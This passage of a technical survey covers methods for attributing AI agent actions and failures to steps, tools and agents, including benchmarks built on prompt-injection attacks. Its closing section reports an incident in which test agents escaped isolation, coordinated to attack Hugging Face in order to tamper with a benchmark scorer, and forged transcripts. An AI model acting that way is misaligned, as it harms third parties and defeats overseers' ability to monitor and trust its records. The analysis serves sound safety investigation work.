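To test the sentence scores, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only those that all five marked. The combined score ranked one of these sentences first in 93.75% of cases, and leave-one-out did so in 81.25%. These percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference is probably two cases. Keeping only unanimous choices also favours sentences whose influence is obvious to any reader, which are the ones an analyst least needs a method to find.

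### Two copies of an order number

Suppose the customer's message and the order record both contain the order number 4417. The correct call has a probability of 0.9 if at least one copy is in the history and 0.1 if neither is. To keep the arithmetic simple, the scores below are differences in probability rather than log-probability.

Leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero, because deleting one leaves the other in place and the probability stays at 0.9. Prefix gain gives the customer's message 0.8, since it comes first and raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The order record then scores zero because it doesn't raise the probability further.

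The Shapley value averages over every order in which the units could have arrived. If the message comes first, it contributes 0.8 and the record contributes 0. If the record comes first, the contributions are reversed. The average is 0.4 each. For $n$ units in a set $N$, let $v(S)$ be the probability of the action when the history contains only the units in $S$. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

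The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $i$.

If the action instead needs both pieces of information, such as an order number from the customer and a price from the record, the leave-one-out and prefix gain scores change but the Shapley values stay the same.

| | Leave-one-out | Prefix gain | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
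| The action needs both | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

Prefix gain favours the first unit when information is repeated and the last one when information has to be combined. Whether favouring the first copy is a flaw depends on how the second copy got there. The order record is in the history only because the agent looked up the number the customer had given, so it is reasonable to credit the customer's message as the source of the number. If the second copy had been in a memory note that the agent would have retrieved anyway, the order of arrival would be an accident and equal credit would make more sense.

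When leave-one-out gives two units a score of zero, it may be that neither matters or that either one alone is enough to produce the action. To tell which, the analyst also has to delete both together, as in the earlier example with two facts. Exact Shapley values take only 64 evaluations for the six units of the refund run, but for long runs analysts have to estimate them from a sample of subsets.

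### A tool, one of its results, or an instruction

Shapley values can also measure how much a whole tool contributes. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) reruns an agent with different subsets $S$ of its tools and compares each answer with the one the agent gives when all tools are available. The value $v(S)$ is the embedding similarity between the two answers. The method always tests the removal of each single tool, then samples a share of the remaining subsets. With eight tools and a share of one half, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256.

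The tests used GPT-4o-mini and simple requests. For "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 in three repetitions. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a music player, the expected tool averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts. Removing the top-ranked tool changed the answer much more than removing the lowest-ranked one, but this check is weak because it uses the same similarity measure as the scores.

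Similarity to the original answer doesn't show whether that answer was right, so a search engine that led the agent to a false claim would score highly if the agent answered differently without it. Horovicz also notes that the scores cover only single exchanges and don't reflect how tools work together or the order of calls.

In the refund run, scores for tools and scores for their results measure different things. The agent can't issue a refund without the refund tool, so that tool would get a high score that doesn't explain why the agent issued one. Without the order system, the agent might apologise, ask the customer for details or pass the case to a person. A score for the order system shows how much the agent depends on looking up orders, which is useful when deciding which tools to provide. To find out whether the news that the parcel was held at a depot led to the refund, the analyst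 has to keep the tool and change the text it returned. The difference is even greater if an agent calls a search engine five times and only one result matters, because a tool score combines all five.

Even a single tool call can be treated as one unit or split into the call and its result. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* treats them as one unit because they form one exchange with the environment. This makes units easier to compare, but it can't distinguish a wrong query by the agent from a bad result from the tool. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training, describes how comparing the outcome before and after a call similarly combines credit for the result with credit for the reasoning it triggers.

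Exact Shapley values are practical to compute when there are few parts. *AEL* (2026) divides an agent into tools, planner and memory, which gives only eight combinations, though its main configuration assigns each module a third of the credit. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score the steps of a skill, a file of written instructions that an agent loads for one type of task. They divided three skills into 9, 10 and 11 steps and ran the agent with every possible subset of each skill's steps, which made 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions. They tried each version on three test tasks, for more than 10,000 runs in all.

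Leave-one-out gave many steps the same score, while the Shapley values distinguished them. With three test tasks, the success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so deleting each of ten steps once gives at most four different scores, and some steps must tie. Part of the advantage of Shapley values may therefore come from averaging over hundreds of runs rather than from the way they divide credit.

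Liu and colleagues judged each ranking by how fast the success rate fell as they excluded the top-ranked steps. The Shapley ranking did best, but they measured the fall on the same versions they had used to calculate the Shapley values. New test tasks would be a fairer check.

The steps that helped most connected a condition to an action, which suggests writing instructions in that form. For example, a block of code specifying when a scheduling agent should try a different machine scored 0.116. A sentence attributing a problem to spell-check or Word's internal file structure scored −0.019, which is too small to treat as harmful with so few test tasks. Liu and colleagues also propose a sampling method that uses at most $3n^2$ versions for $n$ steps. For 11 steps, this is 363 instead of 2,048, but for nine steps it saves only about half. They warn that in a tightly connected procedure, a step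 can score highly only because the rest can't run without it.

### How often the scores find the labelled cause

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, published in August 2026, provides a much larger test than the eight trajectories of Qian and colleagues. It contains 1,351 runs from existing benchmarks in which agents face attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool result. The agent carries out the user's task in 409 runs, does something unsafe in 532 and refuses in 410. Each run has one labelled cause, such as the user's request, an injected instruction or a malicious entry in memory.

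The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first. The column for always choosing the last unit before the action is calculated from the number of runs in which that unit was the cause, and isn't in the paper. The last two columns cover only runs in which the cause came before that unit.

| Action | Always the last unit | Prefix gain | Leave-one-out | Prefix gain, earlier causes | Leave-one-out, earlier causes |
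|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29% | 62% | 37% | 47% | 12% |
| Unsafe | 36% | 34% | 54% | 30% | 37% |
| Refusal | 50% | 15% | 70% | 13% | 45% |

Overall, leave-one-out found the cause in 54% of runs and prefix gain in 37%. Neither method is reliable enough to use without checking its results, and which one works better depends on the type of action.

Leave-one-out does best when the cause comes just before the action, because fewer later entries can repeat or act on the information. In those cases it correctly identified the cause of 85% of unsafe actions and 95% of refusals. In an ordinary task, the agent often takes several steps after the user's request, and those steps make the next one predictable even without the request. This probably explains why leave-one-out found only 12% of the earlier causes of ordinary actions. Both methods scored 100% on ordinary actions whose cause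 came directly before them, but in those runs they had only the system instructions and the user's request to choose from.

The difference between ordinary and unsafe actions also appears within a single dataset. AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under attack, supplied all the ordinary actions and 231 of the unsafe ones. Within AgentDojo, prefix gain falls from 62% on ordinary actions to 35% on unsafe ones, while leave-one-out rises from 37% to 60%. On the smallest set of unsafe actions, from the benchmark's Canary setting, prefix gain did slightly better than leave-one-out, with 37% against 32%.

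For refusals, prefix gain did much worse than always choosing the last unit. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.505 (a cause in first place counts 1, in second place 1/2, in third place 1/3). Only 15% of causes ranked first, so most of the others must have ranked second or third. The opening unit may have ranked above them. If the program scores it against an empty history, its gain includes everything that makes a conversation with an assistant more likely than random text. Qian and colleagues' formula avoids this by starting with the second unit. This explanation for the low score is untested, so anyone who uses prefix gain should check how often the opening unit ranks first.

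For some unsafe actions, the benchmark also labels the steps that lead from the cause to the action. Execution chains are the later steps that carry out the unsafe action, and attack chains are the steps through which the attacker's influence spreads, such as messages that build a false pretext. The table gives the average share of labelled steps that each method placed in its top three.

| Source of the runs | Execution chain: prefix gain | Execution chain: leave-one-out | Attack chain: prefix gain | Attack chain: leave-one-out |
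|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 42% | 80% | 0% | 23% |
| Agent3Sigma Stage | 26% | 64% | 47% | 21% |
| Agent3Sigma Canary | 66% | 90% | 63% | 29% |

Leave-one-out was consistently better at finding the execution steps. Prefix gain was better at finding the attack steps in the two Agent3Sigma sets, but found none in AgentDojo. Only 12 of the Canary runs have an attack chain, so the two figures for those runs are uncertain. An investigator who suspects that a user gradually talked an agent into something should run both methods.

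The labels limit what these results can prove, partly because language models wrote them. The paper mentions human review, but the validation it describes consists of automatic consistency checks and a review by another language model. The paper also acknowledges that some runs have other plausible explanations, so a low score can mean that the method missed the cause or that it found a different one that also mattered.

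### Small models as stand-ins

Prefix gain and leave-one-out both require about one run of the model per unit, and they need the probability of a fixed action, which hosted models often don't provide. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (September 2026) uses small open models, called proxies, to read the history of a run by another model. It takes the auditor's question along with the action. For each proxy, the procedure is:

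1. Turn the question into a choice between the recorded action and an alternative. If the question is where an order number came from, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. A fixed template supplies the wording.
2. Add the choice to the end of the history as options A and B, and compute how far the logit for the recorded action's letter exceeds the logit for the other. Swap the letters, repeat and average the two differences. This takes two forward passes, meaning two ordinary runs of the network, and reduces any preference the model has for a letter. Call the average $J$.
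3. Run one backward pass, which computes the gradient of $J$ for every token of the history at once.
4. Increase the scores of tokens that resemble the words of the question. With $e_i$ for the input vector of token $i$ and $\hat q$ for the average vector of the question's main words, the score is

$$w_i = \big\|\nabla_{e_i} J\big\|_1 \, \exp\!\big(\cos(e_i, \hat q)/\tau\big).$$

5. Add up the scores in each history unit and divide by the square root of its number of tokens, so that long units don't win through length alone.

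The constant $\tau$ sets how much the question's words matter. If one token has a similarity of 0.3 and another has 0.1, the first gets 7.4 times the weight at $\tau = 0.1$ but only 1.2 times at $\tau = 1$. The best setting was 0.1 for two of the proxies and 1 for the third.

The paper tests this on A3Bench, its set of questions about the actions of customer-service and office agents. The main test has 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. The table shows how often three proxies, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters, ranked the labelled source first.

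| Method | Passes per question | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix gain | 41 forward | 26% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Leave-one-out | 41 forward | 45% | 32% | 34% |
| Proxy gradients | 2 forward, 1 backward | 38% | 57% | 54% |

The comparison is uneven because prefix gain and leave-one-out don't receive the question. But the question affects the proxy's ranking. On 40 runs, the mean reciprocal rank of the labelled source was 0.67 with the right question, 0.51 with a vague one and 0.36 with a question about a different aspect of the same action. The results for prefix gain with Granite also fit the suspicion about the opening unit, since the method almost never ranked the source first but ranked it in the top three 42% of the time.

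The complete system combines the three proxies. If all three rank the same unit first, the system accepts that unit. Otherwise, Qwen3.5-4B reads the history and chooses among the units that any proxy placed in its top three. The system found the source for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best frontier model the paper tested. The 95% intervals overlap (61 to 68% and 57 to 64%), and stronger frontier models already exist.

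This result depends on both the gradients and Qwen3.5-4B. The proxies agreed on 38% of the questions and were right on 77% of those. Qwen3.5-4B chose correctly on 57% of the rest, so it supplied more than half of all correct answers. Combining the proxies' rankings without it gave 57.2% accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B reached only 53.9% when choosing from the whole history, so the shortlist helped it considerably.

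The average also hides large differences between types of question.

| Question | Proxy system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 86% | 54% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to the action? | 42% | 22% |
| Where did a value in the action come from? | 36% | 68% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 95% | 99% |

When the proxy system got the origin of a value wrong, it chose a later mention 73% of the time. In one run, a postcode first appeared in an order record at step 12, and the agent used it for a different order at step 17 before putting it into the customer's account. The system chose step 17 as the origin. The gradients measure how sensitive the choice is to each copy in the finished text, not which copy came first. For a literal value such as a postcode, searching the log for its first appearance is a sensible first step and doesn't need a model.

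The proxy system's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 also depends on which questions are included and how they are weighted. Without the questions that a reviewer flagged because another source was plausible, the proxy system scores 70.4% and Claude 67.9%. If the four types are weighted equally on this smaller set, Claude leads 66.4% to 65.0%.

### What a proxy can explain

A gradient from a 2-billion-parameter model shows which text that model is sensitive to, but GPT-4.1 may have acted because of something else. *Auditing Agent Actions* acknowledges this and claims only to recover the visible basis of an action.

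The paper also examines whether a proxy has to behave like the acting model. It uses runs by Qwen3.5-9B, whose open weights make the acting model's own gradients available for comparison. Two Granite models reproduced the recorded actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B did, yet their gradients ranked the labelled sources higher. The paper takes this as support for using separate proxies.

This result is a weak answer to the objection because the labels come from GPT-5.6 and human reviewers who read the transcripts. A proxy that is good at recognising relevant text will match those labels whether or not the text influenced the agent. If the labels had recorded what influenced Qwen3.5-9B, we would expect its own gradients to do at least as well as those of a less similar model, although gradients are a noisy measure.

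This is enough for audits concerned only with the record, but the objection matters when the shop wants to prevent the next refund. A cautious proxy might assign a low probability to a refund with or without the note about top ratings, and so rank the note low, even though the note raised the acting model's refund rate from 5% to 60%. A different proxy might rank the shop's rule about satisfied customers first because it sounds relevant, although deleting the rule would not change the acting model's behaviour.

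Rerunning the acting model can settle this without access to its weights. In the A3Bench test, each proxy ranked the labelled source among its top five units for 81 to 87% of the questions. An analyst could remove each of the five in turn and run the agent from that point 100 times with simulated tools, then compare the results with 100 unedited runs from the same point. This would take at most 1,000 runs. If the refund rate stays the same without the top-ranked unit, the proxy has identified text that is relevant to the refund but wasn't necessary for it.

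## Finding the step and the agent responsible for a failure

When a run fails, an engineer usually needs to know which step to fix and, in a team of agents, which agent took it, rather than a ranking of the whole history. Researchers call that step the decisive error, but they define it differently, and which agent is responsible can depend on the definition.

### One failure, four culprits

In this invented run, a shop owes a customer 10 euros for a late parcel, and a team of agents pays 60.

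| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks for "the refund policy" without saying which version |
| 2 | Lookup agent | Returns last year's policy, which refunds the full price of a late order |
| 3 | Decision agent | Applies that policy and proposes 60 euros |
| 4 | Checker | Approves, although its job is to compare proposals with the current policy |
| 5 | Payment agent | Sends 60 euros, which the shop can't take back |

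Someone who reads the log and labels the root cause would probably choose step 2, where the wrong policy enters the run.

Another definition of the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. If the coordinator had asked for the current policy in step 1, the lookup agent would have returned it and the customer would have received 10 euros. Step 1 is therefore the decisive error, if a vague request counts as a mistake.

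Under a stricter definition, the decisive error is the earliest step after which every continuation fails. In this example it is step 5, because any of the agents could still notice the error until the money leaves the account. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for its benchmark, TraceElephant, but adds a rule about roles. If a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake, the decisive error is the step where that agent misses it, which would be step 4 here.

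All four answers are accurate, and each suggests a different repair. The shop could reword the coordinator's instructions, delete the old policy, fix the checker or have a person approve payments.

The definition based on corrections comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Slightly simplified, it is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\},$$

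where $\tau$ is the recorded run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Much depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in almost every run, because a run with its first mistake corrected and no later ones should succeed. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, instead let the real agents continue from the corrected step, and those agents can make new mistakes. If they then succeed in six of ten attempts, the formula doesn't say whether that is enough.

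"Every continuation fails" is also hard to apply to agents that sample their words, since they nearly always have some small chance of recovering. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, avoid this by checking only whether success is still possible in the environment. In τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step, including nearly 40% of airline failures but about 2% of retail failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach. The strict definition therefore identifies no step in the remaining failures, and the benchmark's label for them is the point where the agent gave up.

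Some methods combine the definitions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a language model to find the critical step, described as the root cause that sets off later errors and without which the run could have succeeded. The prompt also tells the model to prefer the earliest of similar candidates. On the invented run, these instructions favour different steps, so the answer would depend on which instruction the model gave most weight.

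### Asking a language model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used test, a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches and other tools. A program designed 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, which has five agents.

Three experts marked the responsible agent and step in each log, which took them about 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels, and they settled these cases by discussion. Nobody reran the systems with the mistakes corrected, so the labels record what the experts believed a correction would have achieved.

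Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the labelled step in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

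The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the responsible step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and on Magentic-One's logs no method found the responsible step more than 8.77% of the time.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer can't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. For example, a log of this kind for the invented run would show the checker's approval but not the instructions that made the checker responsible for consulting the current policy.

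TraceElephant records both sides for 220 failures from three systems, one of which is a single agent that repairs software. Chen and colleagues hid parts of these logs to measure how much each part helps attribution. In the table, the judge is an agent that searches the log, and the system description covers the task, the agents' configuration and the code that connects them.

| What the judge can read | Agent found | Step found |
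|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The failures and labels are the same in every row, so the comparison is good evidence that recording inputs helps. Anyone who controls the system can make this change with little effort.

Chen and colleagues also let the judge rerun the system from a suspected step with a different input to see what would have happened. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the judge identified the correct step in six more of the 220 failures. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method covers only three steps after the change, which is often too few to see whether the run would have succeeded. The scoring may also hide some of the benefit. The labels come from experts who read the logs, so if a rerun shows that an expert was wrong, the benchmark counts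 the judge's better answer as an error.

### Which 2026 scores are comparable

ReCast uses a language model's internal vectors to find the step responsible for a failure, instead of asking the model for a verdict. Qwen3.5-27B reads the log, and a smaller network receives Qwen's vectors for each action and their distance from the average in successful runs. Jin and colleagues trained the smaller network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to pick out the labelled step. Like the proxies' gradients in the previous section, the vectors come from the model that reads the log, not from the agents that failed.

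The table gives the percentage of failures in which each method's first choice was the labelled step. Captain-Agent is the program that assembles teams automatically.

| Method | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16 | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 27 | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32 | 19 | 29 | 16 |
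| ReCast | 45 | 33 | 36 | 27 |

Figures within a column are comparable because Jin and colleagues ran all the methods on the same logs, but figures from different papers often aren't, even when the benchmark has the same name. For example, on the Magentic-One logs in TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues found the responsible step 23 to 25% of the time with the all-at-once question, while Jin and colleagues got 4 to 10% with three newer models. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse at reading logs, so the gap probably comes from how each team prepared the text and which steps it allowed as answers.

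ReCast's highest scores, 91% on the Who&When Pro benchmark and 84% on AFTraj-2K, are even less comparable with those in the table because Jin and colleagues trained it in each case on other runs from the same benchmark. Each Who&When Pro run also contains a single inserted error, so the correct answer is known for certain, but an inserted error may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes. The runs must also be short, since a random guess is right 26% of the time.

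Stronger general models have also become better at finding the responsible step without special training. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the labelled step in 45% of failed runs when given the all-at-once question, while the best method based on the run's structure found it in 21%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50% in repeated trials.

All these scores need comparing with a guess based on position. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time in their data, without reading a word of the run. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the same rule fell to near chance. They recommend reporting

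$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best positional rule},$$

where the rule names the first, middle or last step. To be fair to the method, the analyst picks the best rule on half of the runs and measures its accuracy on the other half. With this correction, the methods they tested gained nothing on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data. Jin and colleagues compare ReCast with naming the first step or a random one, but not the last.

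### When several steps are right

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has no single correct label. Three experts independently examined every step of 289 failed runs. For each step they considered a cause of the failure, they wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about the causes in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, the disagreement is about strategy. One analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code.

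When a failure has more than one valid answer, labels that record only one of them limit the score a judge can expect. Suppose that 60% of failures have two equally good answers, the rest have one, and the label records a valid answer at random. A judge that always named a valid step would then score $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ on average. Compared with that maximum, a score of 45% is better than it first appears, but a score of 14% is still poor.

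In and colleagues attribute the low scores in earlier work largely to the benchmarks. When they sampled several answers from each language model, the models recovered many of the experts' different attributions. However, naming several steps gives a model more chances to match an expert, so the fair comparison is with a random set of the same number of steps. Disagreement between experts can also mean that one of them is wrong. Their ranking sensibly allows for this by putting the steps that all three experts marked ahead of those that two marked, which gives an engineer an order in which to investigate.

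### Correct the step and run it again

When it is disputed which of two steps caused a failure, replaying the run from just before each step, with that step corrected, can show whether both matter, but few researchers do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found only three.

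Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around such reruns. Their agents work in a simulated online shop, where they have to apply refund policies, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state of the shop, so the score doesn't depend on a model's opinion. For each failed run, the test works as follows:

1. A language model reads the failed run, picks one step $t$ and proposes a single replacement action $a'$.
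2. The program repeats every earlier action and checks that each result matches the log exactly.
3. It carries out $a'$, and the original agent continues until it finishes. It does this five times.
4. It repeats step 3 with the agent's own action $a_t$ in place of $a'$. Canale and Soulis call this the placebo.

With $Y = 1$ for a successful continuation, the score, called causal repair, is

$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t).$$

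The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

The study used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. To exclude failures caused by bad luck, it kept only tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three attempts, and only runs that rarely succeeded when restarted at their first irreversible action. Thirteen models proposed corrections. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32, though it reached 47 with more reasoning. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. For five of the failures, no model proposed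 a correction that worked.

One failed run, in which an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, shows what replay adds to a label. The agent's refunds passed the final check, but the email to the customer was missing or incomplete.

| Proposed correction | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
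| Look up an order at step 34 (Claude Fable 5.1 and Haiku 5.5) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Increase a refund at step 42 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

A benchmark that labels only one step as responsible would count either step 34 or step 43 as wrong, although corrections at both seem to help. If the label were step 43, the benchmark would also treat the change at step 42 as nearly correct, even though that change replaced a correct refund with a wrong one.

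But five continuations are too few to draw a firm conclusion about a single run. If looking up the order had no effect, all three successes among the ten continuations would still fall on the corrected side about one time in 12. For the email, the chance is one in 42. The averages over 62 runs are much more reliable, but an engineer investigating one incident should run more continuations.

As with *CausalFlow*'s test, a successful correction doesn't prove that the original step was at fault. The refunds were already right, so it isn't clear what the lookup at step 34 fixed. It may only have changed what the agent did next. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not target the earliest cause. A capable model can also do part of the agent's work in its replacement action, for example by writing the email with the correct total. Shah's method avoids this by redrawing the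 step from the same agent instead of correcting it, but it then measures how much chance at that step mattered, not whether the step was at fault.

Scores based on repair can differ from scores based on agreement. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first, with 87%, but was eighth in causal repair. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. Some of the mismatch must be noise because the repair scores are so close. The result for the last step is clearer. Naming it can earn a high score against labels, but when GPT-6.1 Sol had to correct the final step of every run, its causal repair fell from 45 to 28 points.

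Explaining a failure afterwards is also easier than preventing it, for at least one model. In a second test, a supervisor reviewed each run before every irreversible action and could replace one action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 31 points' worth of failures this way, compared with 45 when it could read the whole run and knew it had failed. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference.

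Replay can test explanations about a run's history as well as about single actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment on mathematics and logic problems in which researchers moved the same wrong claim from the model's own reasoning to a user message, a tool result or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Where a mistake appears to come from may therefore help explain why it went uncorrected in a failed run.

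### Feature scores and trace diagnosis

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to find what many failed runs have in common. One uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that scores how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. In the other, a language model reads each run and checks it against a list of possible faults.

They first applied SHAP and a similar method, LIME, to a simple classifier that decides whether a job advertisement is for an IT position. When they altered the text slightly, the ranking of words by importance stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Both methods assume a model that makes one decision from one text, as this classifier does.

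The agent runs covered 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 read each run without knowing the outcome and flagged six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the task's state. In the airline runs, GPT-5 flagged lost state in 53% of failures and 19% of successes. Runs flagged for lost state succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the rest.

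Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags and used SHAP to score each flag's contribution. Misalignment with the user's intent scored highest, followed by lost state and incorrect tool calls. This ranking shows which faults help predict failure across all the runs, but not what went wrong in a particular run. The flagged passages in that run's trace can show this, and the paper concludes that agents need diagnosis based on traces.

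I agree with that conclusion, but the experiment is a weak test of it. SHAP received only six yes-or-no values per run, with no information about steps, so it could not locate a fault. The methods that score individual messages and tool results, described in the previous section, would have been a stronger comparison.

The trace diagnosis is also correlational. Nobody corrected the lost state and reran the agent, so the fault may just be more common on difficult tasks. GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempt more also make more harmless mistakes. The samples are also small. The percentages for lost state correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper's summary of the same benchmark lists 22 failures and 28 successes. Only two of the web research runs succeeded,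 so comparing successes with failures there has almost no value.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

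Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to work out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, with the raw chains of thought that outside analysts rarely see. This was far too much to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used an estimated $400,000 worth of computing credits.

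The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they examined the reasons agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack. The most common was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others were to find solutions to particular tasks and to obtain credentials or shared infrastructure.

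The message board supports this reading. The attack grew out of earlier group projects to deceive the scorer. A flaw in the benchmark had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and within hours the group had found a way to produce the expected answers without solving anything, so stolen answers would have added little. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

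Stated reasons can be rationalisations, as the resampling experiments on blackmail suggest. Here, the agents' messages and circumstances fit the reasons they gave, which makes the account more credible than the chains of thought alone would. A stronger test would put fresh agents in a simulated copy of the situation, tell half of them that the scorer checks only the answer, and compare how many in each half join.

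The investigators also tried to measure the influence of one agent that coordinated much of the work. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, nine had received an assignment that originated with it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be between about 15% and 50%. Even a high share wouldn't make this agent the decisive cause, because many others were already working on the same projects before it assigned them. The earliest correctable step might instead be the impossible tasks or the failed isolation, which no agent was responsible for.

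A small fraction of the agents' communication is missing from the records, and the investigators don't know why many agents stopped early on 12 July. Agents had also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such forgeries, not counting any that went unnoticed. The forgeries the investigators found were small tests that were easy to notice, and they saw no sign that agents had altered the original source of the transcripts.

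OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the security breach. OpenAI's own report drew partly on this investigation, so agreement between the two accounts isn't fully independent confirmation. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

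The investigation also left out training, although Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would remove its causes. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

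## How training assigns credit across steps and tools

During training, the model attempts a task, and a program scores the result and changes the weights so that some of the tokens the model wrote become more probable and others less. Deciding how strongly to reinforce each token, step or tool call is an attribution problem known as credit assignment.

### From one reward to thousands of tokens

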